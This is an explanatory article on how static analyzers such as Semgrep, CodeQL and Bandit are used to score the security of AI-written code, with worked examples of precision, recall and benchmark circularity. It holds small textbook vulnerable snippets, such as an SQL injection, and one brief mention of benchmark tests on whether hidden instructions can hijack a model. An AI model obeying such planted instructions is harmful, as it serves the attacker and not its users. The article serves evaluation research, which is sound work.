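# Rule-based static analyzers as judges of the security of AI-written code

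## What it means for an analyzer to judge AI-written code

A static analyzer is a program that inspects source code without running it and reports the places that match its rules. Software teams use analyzers to find security mistakes before they release code. Researchers who study large language models also use analyzers to judge how often a given model writes insecure programs. They give the model a set of programming tasks, run an analyzer over the answers, and count an answer as secure if the analyzer reports nothing. They use the resulting percentages to compare models and to test prompts meant to make code safer. Most published figures come from models weaker than the leading ones of late 2026, so each figure describes only the model tested, at the time of the test.

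In one example, GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, wrote a small web function that redirects visitors to another web address after checking the address against a pattern meant to keep them on one trusted site. The model had reviewed its first draft for security problems and then rewritten it. Firouzi and Ghafari (2026), in *Persistent Human Feedback, LLMs, and Static Analyzers for Secure Code Generation*, judged the rewritten function vulnerable because the check is incomplete and some outside addresses may still pass it. The static analyzers reported nothing, so a benchmark that relies on them would count the function as secure.

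When a program is recorded as secure because an analyzer reported nothing, the result shows only that one version of the analyzer, with one selection of rules switched on, found no match in the program's text. The analyzer may have had no rule for a mistake in the program, and nobody need have read the code or tried to attack it. Often the result covers only one type of mistake. In *Benchmarking Prompt Engineering Techniques for Secure Code Generation with GPT Models*, Bruni, Gabrielli and colleagues (2025) scanned Python programs from three GPT models with two analyzers, Semgrep and CodeQL. Their main measure counts a program as vulnerable only if both analyzers report the weakness that the task was likely to provoke. It doesn't count a program if only one analyzer reports that weakness, or if the program has only unrelated weaknesses.

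Bruni and colleagues present their numbers as a way to compare prompts and advise against reading them as an absolute measure of security. In support, they cite an earlier study of two models in which analyzers found far fewer weaknesses than a manual search, but the ratio between the two models' counts was about the same with either method. This argument holds only if the analyzers miss a similar share of insecure programs under every prompt.

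### Rules, flags and oracles

A rule describes one risky pattern in code, or one risky route that data can take through a program. The rules switched on for a scan make up its rule set. *Static Analysis Guidance for Secure LLM Code Generation* (Lunghi, Djire and colleagues, 2026), for instance, used a fixed set of 225 Semgrep rules in its experiments. When code matches a rule, the analyzer raises a flag that gives the rule and the line, and code with no flag counts as clean.

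Security rules usually carry a number from the Common Weakness Enumeration, or CWE, which MITRE's *About CWE* describes as a community-developed list of common software and hardware weaknesses. CWE-89 is SQL injection, in which outside input changes the meaning of a database command. CWE-78 is the equivalent for operating system commands. An evaluator can use these numbers to match a tool's flag to a task designed around the same weakness, or to a human reviewer's label.

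An oracle is whatever an evaluation uses to decide whether a program is secure. It may be an analyzer, a reviewer's label, a security test or an attempted attack, and two oracles of the same kind can differ. *PurpCode* (2025) compares two analyzers, CodeQL and Amazon's CodeGuru, as oracles for the same models. CodeGuru's flags covered 11 of the 25 weaknesses on MITRE's 2024 list of the most dangerous, and CodeQL's covered 4.

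### Practice, weakness, vulnerability, exploit

"Insecure" can mean several things, and oracles differ in which of them they detect. For example, a function that builds a database command by joining pieces of text shows an insecure coding practice, whatever the text is, because security guidance warns against building commands this way.

If some of that text could come from outside, the function also has a weakness, which MITRE defines as a condition that could, in certain circumstances, contribute to the introduction of vulnerabilities. The boundary between a poor coding practice and a weakness is not firm. One of the definitions in the glossary entry *weakness* from NIST, the US standards institute, equates the two.

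The CVE Program's *CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) Operational Rules* (2026), which govern the public catalogue of known vulnerabilities, reserve the word "vulnerability" for cases where a particular product contains at least one weakness that an attacker could use to harm the product's confidentiality, integrity or availability. "Exploitable vulnerability" is redundant under that definition, but in evaluations of AI-written code it usually means that someone demonstrated the vulnerability by running a successful attack on the program.

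These distinctions affect a tool's score. If the joined text is always a fixed string from inside the program, the practice is still poor, but an attacker cannot exploit it. *Benchmark*, a suite of Java test cases for security tools from the Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP), counts a flag on such code as an error by the tool. The project concedes that a weakness is present, and some tool makers think the flag is appropriate. Several vendors also disagreed with OWASP about what an attacker controls. They disputed its view that cookies were not a realistic source of attack for cross-site scripting, the injection of hostile script into a web page, so OWASP dropped a group of test cases in August 2015.

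AI-written test programs make the question harder. A benchmark answer is often a single function with no surrounding application, so it is hardly a product in the CVE Program's sense. Bruni and colleagues point out that isolated snippets lack the architecture and operating environment of real software. A reviewer labeling a snippet therefore has to assume who would call the function and with what data. An analyzer's rule has a similar assumption built in, which may differ from the reviewer's.

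### Four outcomes in a hundred programs

Suppose a model writes 100 programs, and a more trustworthy oracle has classified 40 as insecure and 60 as secure. An analyzer then flags 30 of the 100. The numbers in this table are invented.

| | Insecure | Secure | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 20 (true positives) | 10 (false positives) | 30 |
| Clean | 20 (false negatives) | 50 (true negatives) | 70 |
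| Total | 40 | 60 | 100 |

GPT-4o's redirect function would sit among the false negatives: insecure, but clean.

Recall is the share of insecure programs that the analyzer flags, here 20 of 40, or 50%. Precision is the share of flagged programs that are insecure, 20 of 30, or 67%. The base rate is the share of all programs that are insecure, 40 of 100, or 40%. A study that relied only on the analyzer would give the model a security score of 70%, since the analyzer did not flag 70 of the programs. The true figure is 60%, and 20 of the 70 unflagged programs are insecure.

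Precision means little unless it is compared with the base rate, the share of all programs that are insecure. Suppose a second analyzer also flags 30 programs, of which 12 are insecure and 18 are secure. Its precision is 40%, which is what we would expect from picking 30 programs at random. The 70 programs it doesn't flag are no safer, since 28 of them, again 40%, are insecure. Yet the security score is 70% with either analyzer. A flag is informative only if flagged programs are insecure more often than programs in general, and we can't tell from the score alone whether they are.

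The same condition has another form. An informative analyzer flags a larger share of the insecure programs than of the secure ones. The first analyzer flags 50% of the insecure programs and 17% of the secure ones; the second flags 30% of each. OWASP scores tools by this difference, known as Youden's index, which comes to 0.33 for the first analyzer and 0 for the second. A tool that flags everything has perfect recall and an index of 0. So does a tool that flags nothing, and a coin toss does no better on average. The link between the two forms is exact. Write *b* for the base rate, *R* for recall, *F* for the share of secure programs flagged and *f* for the share of all programs flagged. Then

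precision − *b* = *b*(1 − *b*)(*R* − *F*) / *f*

so precision exceeds the base rate exactly when *R* exceeds *F*.

An analyzer's precision on one sample may therefore not hold on another, because precision also depends on the share of programs that are insecure. If the first analyzer checks 100 programs of which only 10 are insecure, it flags 5 of those and 15 of the 90 secure ones, and its precision falls to 25%. If 70 are insecure, it flags 35 of them and 5 of the 30 secure ones, for a precision of 88%. Benchmark designers choose tasks that are likely to lead a model into mistakes, so the share of insecure programs in this literature tends to be high. When Bruni and colleagues ran their two analyzers on answers to HumanEval, a set of ordinary programming exercises, neither raised any security flags.

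Real analyzers can do little better than flagging programs at random. Lunghi and colleagues had DeepSeek-V4.1-flash, an open-weight model, write server applications for BaxBench, a benchmark that tests security by attacking the finished application. Over three runs the model produced 166 working applications. Attacks succeeded against 41.0% of them, and against 38.6% of the 57 that were flagged. With so few flagged applications the gap is probably noise, but there is no sign that flagged applications were more likely to be successfully attacked. On RiskyPy, whose designers selected tasks that lead to flagged code, the analyzers had a recall of 93.8% for the same model, but they flagged 89.6% of all working programs. Of the flagged programs, 47.6% were insecure, compared with 45.5% of all working programs. A language model supplied the RiskyPy security labels, so they are open to some doubt.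 Even so, the figures show that an analyzer can reach high recall by flagging almost everything, while barely separating insecure programs from secure ones.

### Why evaluators choose analyzers

The most obvious reason to judge code with a static analyzer is that it takes much less time and computation than trying to exploit the code. In *Beyond Static Guarantees*, Pourleyli, Urmi and Melo (2026) scanned 1,355 Python files with two analyzers, Bandit and Semgrep, in 77 seconds, without a language model. They then had an agent built on OpenAI's gpt-5.4-nano try to exploit 394 suspected weaknesses, five times each, which took about 18 hours and 71.7 million tokens (the units of text a model reads and writes). The scan averaged about 0.06 seconds per file, and the attacks about 166 seconds per suspected weakness.

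An analyzer's results are also repeatable, so a second team running the same version and rules on the same code should get the same flags. The agents in Pourleyli and colleagues' experiment could reach different verdicts on the same program, which is why the experiment used five attempts and a majority vote.

Another reason to use an analyzer is the volume of code. Bruni and colleagues generated ten answers to each of 202 tasks, so each prompting method they tried on a model produced 2,020 programs. They tried about twenty methods on GPT-3.5-turbo alone, which makes some 40,000 programs, and they write that manual evaluation was not possible at that size. Lunghi and colleagues note that a scan also needs neither a runtime environment nor test inputs. The evaluator therefore doesn't have to set up a database or web server to check a function that expects one.

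Static analyzers do reasonably well at their original purpose, which is helping developers find bugs. In *SATE VI Report*, Delaitre, Black and colleagues (2023) describe an exercise, run by the US standards institute from 2018 to 2023, in which these tools searched for known and deliberately inserted bugs. They conclude that static analysis is useful for finding real security bugs in large code bases, although results varied widely with the type and complexity of the bug. They advise users to test a tool on their own code before relying on it. A team hunting for bugs benefits from every real one the tool finds, even if it misses half, but an evaluator who counts a program as secure when the tool reports nothing will be wrong whenever the tool has missed all of that program's flaws.

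The exercise had a separate track for "sound" tools, which produce no false positives or false negatives for the kinds of bug they cover. The analyzers commonly used in studies of AI-written code come with no such guarantee.

### How common the choice is

Firouzi and Ghafari surveyed papers published in 2025 in leading software-engineering venues and found nine on secure code generation. Eight used at least one analyzer, and the ninth relied on manual inspection. Five studies checked security with CodeQL, which can trace data through a program, four with Bandit, which handles only Python, three with SonarQube, and one with ESLint, a JavaScript tool. The SonarQube studies looked at code quality more broadly, so the evidence that researchers rely on analyzers to judge security comes mainly from the other five.

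Nine papers are a small sample, and Firouzi and Ghafari left out the security conferences, where habits may differ. *WildCode Revisited* (Khanmohammadi, Roy and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar pattern in a larger sample. Its table lists 21 studies from 2023 to 2025 that check the security of model-written code or of models' answers about code, and the accompanying review finds that most rely primarily on static analysis, often with limited dynamic testing or manual inspection.

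Four of the eight analyzer-based studies in Firouzi and Ghafari's survey included manual inspection. In one, two reviewers examined code that the researchers had already filtered as insecure. In another, reviewers discarded false positives from the Bandit and CodeQL warnings. This corrects the top row of the table above but not the bottom row, because reviewers never see an insecure program that got no warning. In a third, researchers counted a program as vulnerable if a reviewer or either of two analyzers found a problem. That lets reviewers catch what the tools miss, but it keeps every false positive.

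Firouzi and Ghafari found that such studies rarely explain how much the human and automated verdicts differed. For example, the two reviewers of filtered code agreed closely with each other (a kappa of 0.82, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is agreement no better than chance), but their paper does not quantify how often they disagreed with the tools. To measure that disagreement, Firouzi and Ghafari had reviewers label 1,080 of the GPT-4o programs from Bruni and colleagues' experiment by hand.

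## How text, syntax and data-flow rules reach a verdict

Reviewers and analyzers can disagree about a program partly because each analyzer rule checks only certain features of the code. Some rules match characters, some match the code's grammatical structure, and some follow data as it moves through the program. Any of these kinds of rule can flag the textbook SQL injection in the short Python function below.

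```python
from flask import request
from django.db import connection

def find_order():
    number = request.args.get("number")
    query = "SELECT * FROM orders WHERE number = '%s'" % number
    with connection.cursor() as cursor:
        cursor.execute(query)
```

The function takes an order number from a web request, inserts it into a database command and runs the result. The `%` operator replaces `%s` with the number. A visitor who sends text containing a quotation mark can end the quoted value early and add instructions to the command. The usual repair keeps the command fixed and passes the number separately, as a parameter: `cursor.execute("SELECT * FROM orders WHERE number = %s", [number])`. The database library then treats the number only as data. Flask and Django are both web frameworks that a real program would seldom use together, but a teaching query discussed below combines them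 in this way.

### Matching characters

The simplest kind of rule is a regular expression, which describes a run of characters. Semgrep's *Stop grepping code* (2020), a blog post by the makers of that analyzer, gives one that is meant to find calls to a risky function named `make_super_user`:

`make_super_user\(.*\)`

The regular expression matches the function's name, an opening parenthesis, any characters, and a closing parenthesis. The search program grep checks a file against it one line at a time and prints the lines that match. Grep doesn't parse the code first, so it treats a Python program like any other text.

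With `execute` in place of the function name, the rule flags the last line of `find_order` and also the repaired version, because both call `execute`. The Semgrep post lists similar mistakes. The original rule matches comments and log messages that only mention the function, and it matches `dont_make_super_user`, a different function whose name ends the same way. It misses calls whose arguments continue on the next line and calls that use an alias given to the function on import. A longer expression would fix some of these errors, but each fix covers only one way of writing the call. The rule does not account for the values the program handles, what other functions do or how a framework behaves.

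A regular expression works in any language and on any fragment of code. Bhatt, Chennabasappa and colleagues (2023), in *Purple Llama CYBERSECEVAL*, combined regular expressions with Semgrep and weggli rules in a detector meant to handle code that does not parse.

### Matching the syntax tree

Semgrep, weggli and Bandit first parse the code into an abstract syntax tree, the structure that a compiler or interpreter also works from. In the tree for `find_order`, the line that creates `query` is an assignment whose right-hand side is a `%` operation with two branches, one for the string and one for the variable `number`. The tools ignore comments and line breaks within a call when matching rules, and the tree marks quoted text as a string, so most of grep's false hits disappear.

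Bandit's *B608* describes a rule for SQL injection that flags strings that resemble SQL statements and that the program builds from pieces. The program may join the pieces with `+` or `%`, with the `format` method, or in an f-string, which inserts variables directly into text. In a copy of the source code on GitHub, Bandit runs the rule on each string in the syntax tree, and the rule checks the nodes above it to find the operation that contains the string. If it also finds a call named `execute` or `executemany` there, it raises its confidence from low to medium. A later version of the code on GitHub also covers strings altered with the `replace` method, and rules of this kind tend to grow this way as people notice other ways to write the same thing.

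For `find_order`, the rule reports a possible SQL injection with medium severity and low confidence. The confidence is low because the function builds the string on one line and runs it on another. The rule doesn't flag the repaired version, because that version doesn't build a string from pieces. The rule doesn't consider where `number` comes from. It would flag the same line if `number` were a constant, or if the program only printed the command.

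Semgrep lets people write rules that look like the code they are meant to find. It parses the rule with the same parser as the program and compares the two trees. The post gives this example:

```
$V = get()
...
eval($V)
```

`$V` stands for any variable, but it must be the same one in both places, and the dots stand for any statements in between. The rule matches a program that gets a value from `get` and later passes it to `eval`, which runs text as code. Semgrep also has built-in rules for recognizing some different ways of writing the same code. It treats two calls as the same if they differ only in the order of their named arguments, and a single pattern covers the three ways of creating a variable in JavaScript. It also matches a function that the program has imported under another name, which is one of the cases grep misses.

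For C and C++ there is weggli. Google Project Zero's *weggli 0.2.3* documents a rule for a classic mistake in C, copying data into a block of memory that may be too small for it:

`{_ $buf[_]; memcpy($buf,_,_);}`

An underscore matches anything. The first part of the rule matches the declaration of an array of any type and size, and the second part matches a `memcpy` call that copies bytes into that array. The last argument of `memcpy` is the number of bytes to copy, and the rule has an underscore there, so it matches every length, including lengths that fit in the array. The documentation describes this style of matching as greedy, with more false positives in exchange for rules that are easy to write.

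A weggli rule can also require that something be absent. For example, one rule finds places where a program uses a pointer without first comparing it with NULL, the value of a pointer that points nowhere. Such a rule can establish that the comparison is in the text, but not that the program handles the result correctly. Similarly, the tree shows that the program calls another function, but a plain pattern can't show what that function does with the data.

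### Following data from source to sink

GitHub's CodeQL stores the program in a relational database, and its rules are queries on that database. Many of its security queries use a data-flow graph. According to GitHub's *About data flow analysis*, each node is something that carries a value when the program runs, such as a variable or an expression. An `if` statement carries no value, so it has no node. An edge means that a value can pass from one node to another. In `x || y`, edges lead from `x` and from `y` to the whole expression, because either could become its value.

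In `find_order`, the untrusted value takes this route:

1. It enters the program through `request`, the source.
2. The function reads it with `args.get` and stores it in `number`.
3. The `%` operator puts it into the text of the command.
4. The function stores the finished text in `query`.
5. `query` becomes the first argument of `cursor.execute`, the sink.

The third step changes the value, because the command is a new, longer string. Ordinary data-flow analysis follows a value only while it stays the same, so it would stop there. Taint tracking adds edges for operations whose result derives from the untrusted value, such as joining strings or, in GitHub's example, computing `y = x + 1`.

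GitHub's *CodeQL zero to hero part 3* (2024), a tutorial by one of the company's security researchers, builds a query that finds this route. Two conditions do most of the work:

```
source = API::moduleImport("flask").getMember("request").asSource()

sink = ec.getArg(0)
```

The first makes Flask's `request` object a source. In the second, `ec` stands for any call to `execute` on a Django database cursor, and the sink is the call's first argument, which holds the text of the command. CodeQL checks whether tainted data can get from a source to a sink, and if so it reports the route as well as the line. The CodeQL query does not flag the repaired function, because the number reaches `execute` only in the second argument.

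The query doesn't describe the code between those two points. It uses what GitHub calls global data flow, so the number can pass through several variables, other functions or object properties on the way. Local data flow stays inside a single function and takes less computation. The tutorial uses it in a query that finds calls to `execute` whose argument is not a fixed string. That query recognizes a fixed string even if the program stores it in a variable first.

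"Pattern matching" describes grep and most of the syntax rules above, but it is a loose label for data-flow analysis, because two programs with hardly any text or structure in common can contain the same flow from source to sink. As with pattern matching, though, people still have to write down what counts as a source, a sink or a sanitizer. CodeQL treats Flask's `request` as a source because someone entered it in a library file. Most Python database libraries follow a common specification, so one description of `cursor.execute` works for many of them, but the tutorial notes that this is unusual. When data passes into an outside library, someone may have to describe what that library does before the analysis can follow the data further.

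Sanitizers must be specified too. GitHub's *Module NoSqlInjectionCustomizations* documents CodeQL's library for detecting injection into non-SQL databases, which includes default sources, sinks and sanitizers and lets users add their own. The tutorial's query has no sanitizers. If `find_order` rejected every order number that contained anything except digits, it would be safe from injection, but the query would still flag the route.

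A single tool can run more than one kind of rule. The Semgrep documentation describes taint rules that follow untrusted data through the body of a function. Such a rule must list its sources, while sanitizers are optional. A Semgrep rule can also consist of a regular expression, according to Semgrep's *Rule structure syntax*. CodeQL can run queries that simply list every call to a given function. If a study reports only that it used Semgrep or CodeQL, readers therefore can't tell which kind of analysis produced a given flag.

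This table compares the rules' verdicts on small variations of `find_order`. The verdicts follow from the text rule for `execute`, Bandit's SQL rule and the tutorial's query as published.

| Version of `find_order` | Text rule | Bandit's rule | CodeQL tutorial query |
|---|---|---|---|
| As printed above | Flagged | Flagged, low confidence | Flagged |
| Builds the string inside the call to `execute` | Flagged | Flagged, medium confidence | Flagged |
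| Passes the number as a parameter | Flagged | Clean | Clean |
| Sets `number` to a constant | Flagged | Flagged, low confidence | Clean |
| Returns the string without running it | Clean | Flagged, low confidence | Clean |
| Receives `number` as an argument, with no caller shown | Flagged | Flagged, low confidence | Clean |
| Lacks the two import lines | Flagged | Flagged, low confidence | Clean |

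The query does best on the constant, which no attacker can change. In the last two rows, however, a clean verdict is weak evidence of safety, because the function may be as dangerous as the original and the query lacks the evidence it needs to flag it. Answers to coding benchmarks are often incomplete in these ways.

### What short snippets leave out

Missing imports matter because a Python program doesn't have to declare the type of object a variable holds. Many libraries have a method called `execute`, and CodeQL tells them apart by tracing each object back to the import that introduced it. Without the import lines, the tutorial's query can't identify its source or its sink. Bandit's SQL rule matches the call by name alone, so it gives the same result with or without the imports. weggli's makers designed it to work with incomplete sources and missing dependencies.

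A source-to-sink rule needs something in the code that it recognizes as untrusted, and a function without its caller may not contain it. GitHub's *SQL query built from user-controlled sources*, the help page for CodeQL's full SQL injection rule, illustrates SQL injection with a function that receives a username as an argument. A line at the end of the file connects the function to a web address, which shows that visitors supply the name. If a benchmark asks only for the function, a model has no reason to write that line. A reviewer can still assume that a visitor is hostile, but the rule has no source to trace.

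In 2024 a user complained to CodeQL's maintainers that CodeQL had not flagged a function that Bandit had (GitHub, *Python SQL Injection not being detected for CWE-089*). The function put a contract name into an SQL command and returned the command as text. A maintainer replied that, taken in isolation, the function was completely safe by CodeQL's standard because it only created a string. CodeQL would flag it only if user-controlled data entered the string and the string reached a place where the program runs it as a command.

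The user then supplied more of the code, and the maintainer found another reason why CodeQL had reported nothing. As far as the maintainer could tell, CodeQL had no description of data tables from Pandas, a widely used Python library, so it could not have found this flaw in any case. The maintainer guessed that Bandit flags anything that looks like a possible SQL injection, which would produce more results and probably more false positives.

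Such differences may greatly affect benchmark scores. In *A Comprehensive Study of LLM Secure Code Generation*, Dai, Xu and Tao (2025) ran three analyzers over the same answers to BigCodeBench, a set of 1,140 Python tasks that mostly ask for a single function. CodeQL rated 99.0% of GPT-4o's answers secure, Bandit 74.8%, and Bearer 64.0%. The gap was similar for the other models in the study.

Dai and colleagues blame gaps in CodeQL's rules. Their example is a function, written by a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5-Coder model, that takes the name of a shell script as an argument and runs the script without checking what it contains. They count this as command injection, but neither CodeQL's default rules for that weakness nor its extended ones flagged it. The lack of a caller could explain the miss equally well, because nothing in the printed function shows that the script's name comes from outside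 the program. But missing callers can't explain the whole gap between the analyzers. In one set of answers that Dai and colleagues examined more closely, Bearer's most frequent finding, with 200 occurrences, was weak cryptography, which a program can use regardless of who supplies its input.

Code that does not parse causes a more basic problem, since tools that depend on a syntax tree cannot apply their rules to it. Lunghi and colleagues tested a method in which a model proposes several repairs for a flagged program. They discarded repairs with broken syntax, because an analyzer reports nothing on them and they would have looked best. In other experiments, they ran Semgrep after each new line while the model was still writing a program, and had to skip the scan whenever the unfinished code was not yet valid Python. An evaluator who counts clean programs without checking that they parse will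 give a model credit for code with syntax errors.

### Rule sets, severity and confidence

Two evaluators can run the same analyzer on the same file and get different verdicts if they enable different rules. CodeQL offers a default suite and an extended one. GitHub's *Python queries for CodeQL analysis* explains that the extended suite runs additional queries, which the tutorial describes as lower in precision and severity. An evaluator who keeps the default suite will miss any weakness that only these additional queries cover. The SQL injection rule is in both suites. GitHub rates its precision as high, but this general rating doesn't measure what share of the rule's flags would be correct on a particular model's code.

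Severity filters have a similar effect. Whoever writes a Semgrep security rule chooses its severity, and every match carries that label regardless of how dangerous the particular program is. The older labels ERROR, WARNING and INFO correspond to high, medium and low. The 225 Semgrep rules that Lunghi and colleagues used were a copy of the `p/security-audit` collection, frozen so that later changes could not alter the results partway through, and the team kept only errors and warnings. A large rule set may contain only a few rules that affect the outcome. In the experiments that ran Semgrep while the model was writing and passed its warnings to the model through the prompt, only 11 of the 225 rules ever interrupted a model.

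The most frequent Semgrep flag on BaxBench, the benchmark of server applications, comes from a rule against letting a server accept connections from any network address. BaxBench requires servers to do this so that its tests can reach them from outside. The rule has the severity WARNING, so an evaluator who kept only errors would not have seen the flag and would have counted many of the flagged applications as clean.

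Bandit gives each flag separate severity and confidence levels, and Lunghi and colleagues filtered on these differently at each stage. When Bandit's report served as feedback for a model, they kept flags of at least medium severity and confidence. When they scored the finished programs, they kept the severity threshold but set none for confidence. They applied no filter for PromSec, an earlier method that rewrites prompts and uses Bandit to measure progress.

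`find_order` would fall between these settings, since Bandit's SQL rule gives it medium severity and low confidence. If no other Bandit rule matched, a model that relied on the filtered report would get no warning about the function, but the final scoring would count it as flagged. Building the string inside the `execute` call would raise the confidence to medium and make the warning appear in the filtered report, although the function would be just as vulnerable.

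## How flags become a security score for a model

A flag concerns a single program, so to score a model, an evaluator also needs a set of tasks and a way of deciding which flags count. An early example is *Asleep at the Keyboard* (Pearce, Ahmad and colleagues, 2021), which tested GitHub Copilot, an assistant that suggests code as a programmer types, while it was still in technical preview. The researchers had Copilot complete 89 short, unfinished programs in many different ways and judged about 40% of the 1,689 results vulnerable.

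### Scenarios built around one weakness

Pearce and colleagues wrote each unfinished program, or scenario, so that an obvious way of finishing it could introduce one particular CWE. The main set had three scenarios for each of 18 weaknesses from MITRE's 2021 list of the 25 most dangerous, leaving out the seven that the team's setup could not test for. In one scenario, Copilot had to complete a C program by converting three random numbers to text. Its top suggestion set aside 32 characters for each number, but a number of that type can need 48, so the program may write past the end of the space.

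The team requested up to 25 completions per scenario, fixed minor errors such as a missing brace, and discarded duplicates and programs that still would not compile or parse. It then ran CodeQL with only the query for the scenario's target weakness. Where CodeQL could not test for the weakness, the team inspected the programs manually. According to the study's tables, the team used CodeQL for 57 scenarios and manual inspection for 32, including all 18 in the hardware language Verilog.

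The 40% figure therefore combines CodeQL's verdicts with the authors' own. In the main set, CodeQL marked 347 of 814 programs as vulnerable (43%), and the authors marked 130 of 270 (48%). These rates don't show how CodeQL compares with the authors, because the two judged scenarios with different weaknesses. Without the manual review, the study would have had no result for some weaknesses, such as sensitive web pages that don't check who the visitor is.

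The choice of scenarios also favored CodeQL. Pearce and colleagues took 28 of the 54 scenarios in the main set from CodeQL's own examples and documentation, which they considered the best source because those scenarios were ready to test with CodeQL. Developers naturally document a rule with code that it handles, so CodeQL probably performed better on these scenarios than it would on unfamiliar code.

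Other choices lowered the rate. The team counted a program as vulnerable only if it definitely contained the weakness. If Copilot built an SQL command unsafely but stopped before running it, the program counted as secure, and if the program called a function that didn't exist, the team assumed that the function was safe. Only the weakness that the scenario targeted could count, though a login function might be open to SQL injection and also store passwords badly. The code also didn't have to do what the prompt asked, so the team judged a program that updated a database record instead of deleting it on security alone.

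In a separate experiment on SQL injection, small changes to the prompt greatly changed how many completions were vulnerable. With the basic prompt, 6 of 25 were vulnerable. When the file already contained another database function that was written securely, 0 of 18 were vulnerable, compared with 17 of 18 when that function was insecure. The model's security score therefore ranged from 6% to 100% depending on the surrounding code, even though the model, the weakness and the analyzer stayed the same.

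### CyberSecEval

Pearce and colleagues wrote scenarios and operated Copilot by hand, which limited the number of tasks. Meta's CyberSecEval, released in December 2023, automated both task writing and grading. Its central component, the Insecure Code Detector, combines the regular expressions, Semgrep rules and weggli rules mentioned in the previous section. The detector has about 189 rules for 50 CWEs in C, C++, C#, Java, JavaScript, PHP, Python and Rust. Bhatt and colleagues aimed to cover the ten most important patterns in each language. They say the detector targets insecure coding practices rather than specific vulnerabilities, so it can flag code without evidence that an attacker could reach it.

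The benchmark works as follows:

1. The detector scans a large collection of open-source code and picks out lines that match its rules.
2. For an "autocomplete" test, the ten lines before a flagged line become the prompt, and the model continues from there.
3. For an "instruct" test, a language model turns the flagged line and the code around it into a request in ordinary English, such as a request for C code that reads a certain type of file.
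4. The detector scans the answer. If it finds no match, the model passes the test.

With *N*ₐ autocomplete tests and *N*ᵢ instruct tests, the overall score is

pass rate = (autocomplete tests passed + instruct tests passed) / (*N*ₐ + *N*ᵢ)

and Bhatt and colleagues also report a separate pass rate for each test type. They tried the benchmark on seven models from the Llama 2, Code Llama and GPT families. On average the detector flagged 30% of answers. CodeLlama-34b-instruct, for example, passed 75% of its tests.

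To check the detector, Bhatt and colleagues labeled 50 answers in each language by hand, or 400 in total if every language had its full 50. Against these labels, the detector had a precision of 96% and a recall of 79%. They concede that the detector is imperfect but consider it good enough to measure a model's overall tendency across hundreds of tests.

### When the same rules set the task and grade it

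CyberSecEval is circular because it uses the same rules to choose its prompts and to grade the answers. If no rule describes a weakness, the benchmark has no prompts designed to provoke it, and a model that introduces it anyway is not penalized. A rule's errors can also repeat. If a rule flags a harmless line in an open-source project, that line becomes the basis of a test, and a model that writes the same line will probably fail because the rule flags it again.

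The manual check only partly solves this problem. Human labels can reveal the detector's mistakes, but the labeled answers all came from prompts that lead toward code the rules match. In ordinary programming, more of the flaws would be types the detector has no rule for, so its recall would probably be below 79%. Bhatt and colleagues also don't explain how they chose the 50 answers per language, or whether the labelers knew the detector's results.

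Circularity may also account for part of the study's best-known finding, that models better at coding write more insecure code. Bhatt and colleagues suggest that stronger models learn more of the bad habits in their training data. But they measured coding ability with BLEU, which scores how closely a text overlaps with a reference, and the reference was the open-source code used to make the test. Since that code contains the flagged line, a model that reproduces it closely will score high on BLEU and is also likely to match the same rule, whatever its general ability. A weak model that writes something unrelated will score low on BLEU and pass the security test.

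The detector often fails to flag even the original code. Peng, Cui and colleagues (2025) report in *CWEVAL* that CyberSecEval's own analyzer still flagged only 562 of the benchmark's 1,916 vulnerable samples, or 29%. They attribute this to the samples being incomplete excerpts with syntax errors and missing dependencies. The detector first found the lines in complete files, and many of its rules apparently fail without the rest of the file.

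So a model that answered with exactly the insecure code in those samples would pass about 71% of the time. The seven models in Meta's study had an average pass rate of 70%. The two numbers are not strictly comparable, since a model's answer to an instruction may be more complete than an excerpt and easier to parse. The 29% isn't an estimate of recall either, because it compares the detector with its own earlier verdicts, some of which may have been wrong. Peng and colleagues were also presenting a rival benchmark. Still, an evaluator using CyberSecEval would want to know how a verbatim copy of the insecure original scores before interpreting a pass rate of 70% or 75%.

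Later versions of CyberSecEval kept both types of coding test. *LLMSecCode* (2024) lists them beside newer tests, such as whether a model can exploit vulnerable programs and whether hidden instructions can hijack it. A second language model judges the answers in several of the newer tests.

Other researchers have used the detector to judge code. *Give LLMs a Security Course* (2025), which presents CodeGuarder, a method for giving a model security advice, defines its "Security Rate" as the share of programs that the detector verifies as secure. The definition cites the detector's 96% precision but not its 79% recall, although recall matters more for a score that counts clean programs. *Activating Latent Security Knowledge through LLM-Guided Risk Analysis for Secure Code Generation* (2026) tested the detector and CodeQL as judges and concluded that their recall and precision were too low for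 scoring benchmarks. It recommends its own method, a language model trained as a judge, so the comparison is not neutral.

### Correcting the flag rate

If we know an analyzer's precision and recall, we can estimate how many programs are really insecure. Multiplying the flag rate by precision removes the false positives and leaves the insecure programs that the analyzer caught. Dividing by recall then adds the ones it missed:

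share insecure = flag rate × precision / recall

For CyberSecEval's average this gives 30% × 0.96 / 0.79, or about 36.5%. The security score falls from 70% to 63.5%.

Uncertainty in the manual check carries over to the estimate. If the detector flagged 30% of the 400 labeled answers, the sample contained about 146 insecure programs, and the 95% margin on a recall of 79% is about seven percentage points either way. With that uncertainty alone, the share of insecure programs could be anywhere from about 34% to 40%. For a single language, with perhaps 18 insecure programs among 50, the margin on recall is nearly 20 points either way.

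The correction also assumes that precision and recall are the same for the model in question as for the labeled sample. Precision usually isn't, since it falls with the base rate. One can avoid that problem by using *F*, the share of secure programs that the analyzer flags. With *f* for the flag rate and *R* for recall,

share insecure = (*f* − *F*) / (*R* − *F*)

Using Meta's figures, *F* is about 1.9%. Both formulas necessarily estimate that 36.5% of the average model's programs are insecure. For a much safer model with a flag rate of 5%, the formula based on precision gives 6.1%, while the one based on *F* gives 4.0%. As models improve, an evaluator who keeps using an old precision figure will increasingly overstate the number of insecure programs.

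Recall depends on the types of mistake a model makes, and no formula can correct for a change in it. As an invented example, suppose that a set of rules catches 90% of easily detected flaws, such as calls to an outdated function, and 20% of hard-to-detect ones, such as a missing permission check. Two models each write 100 programs, and 40 of each model's programs are insecure. For simplicity, each insecure program has one flaw and there are no false positives.

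| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Programs with an easily detected flaw | 30 | 10 |
| Programs with a flaw that is hard to detect | 10 | 30 |
| Flagged programs | 27 + 2 = 29 | 9 + 6 = 15 |
| Security score | 71% | 85% |
| Programs that are really secure | 60% | 60% |
| Recall | 72.5% | 37.5% |

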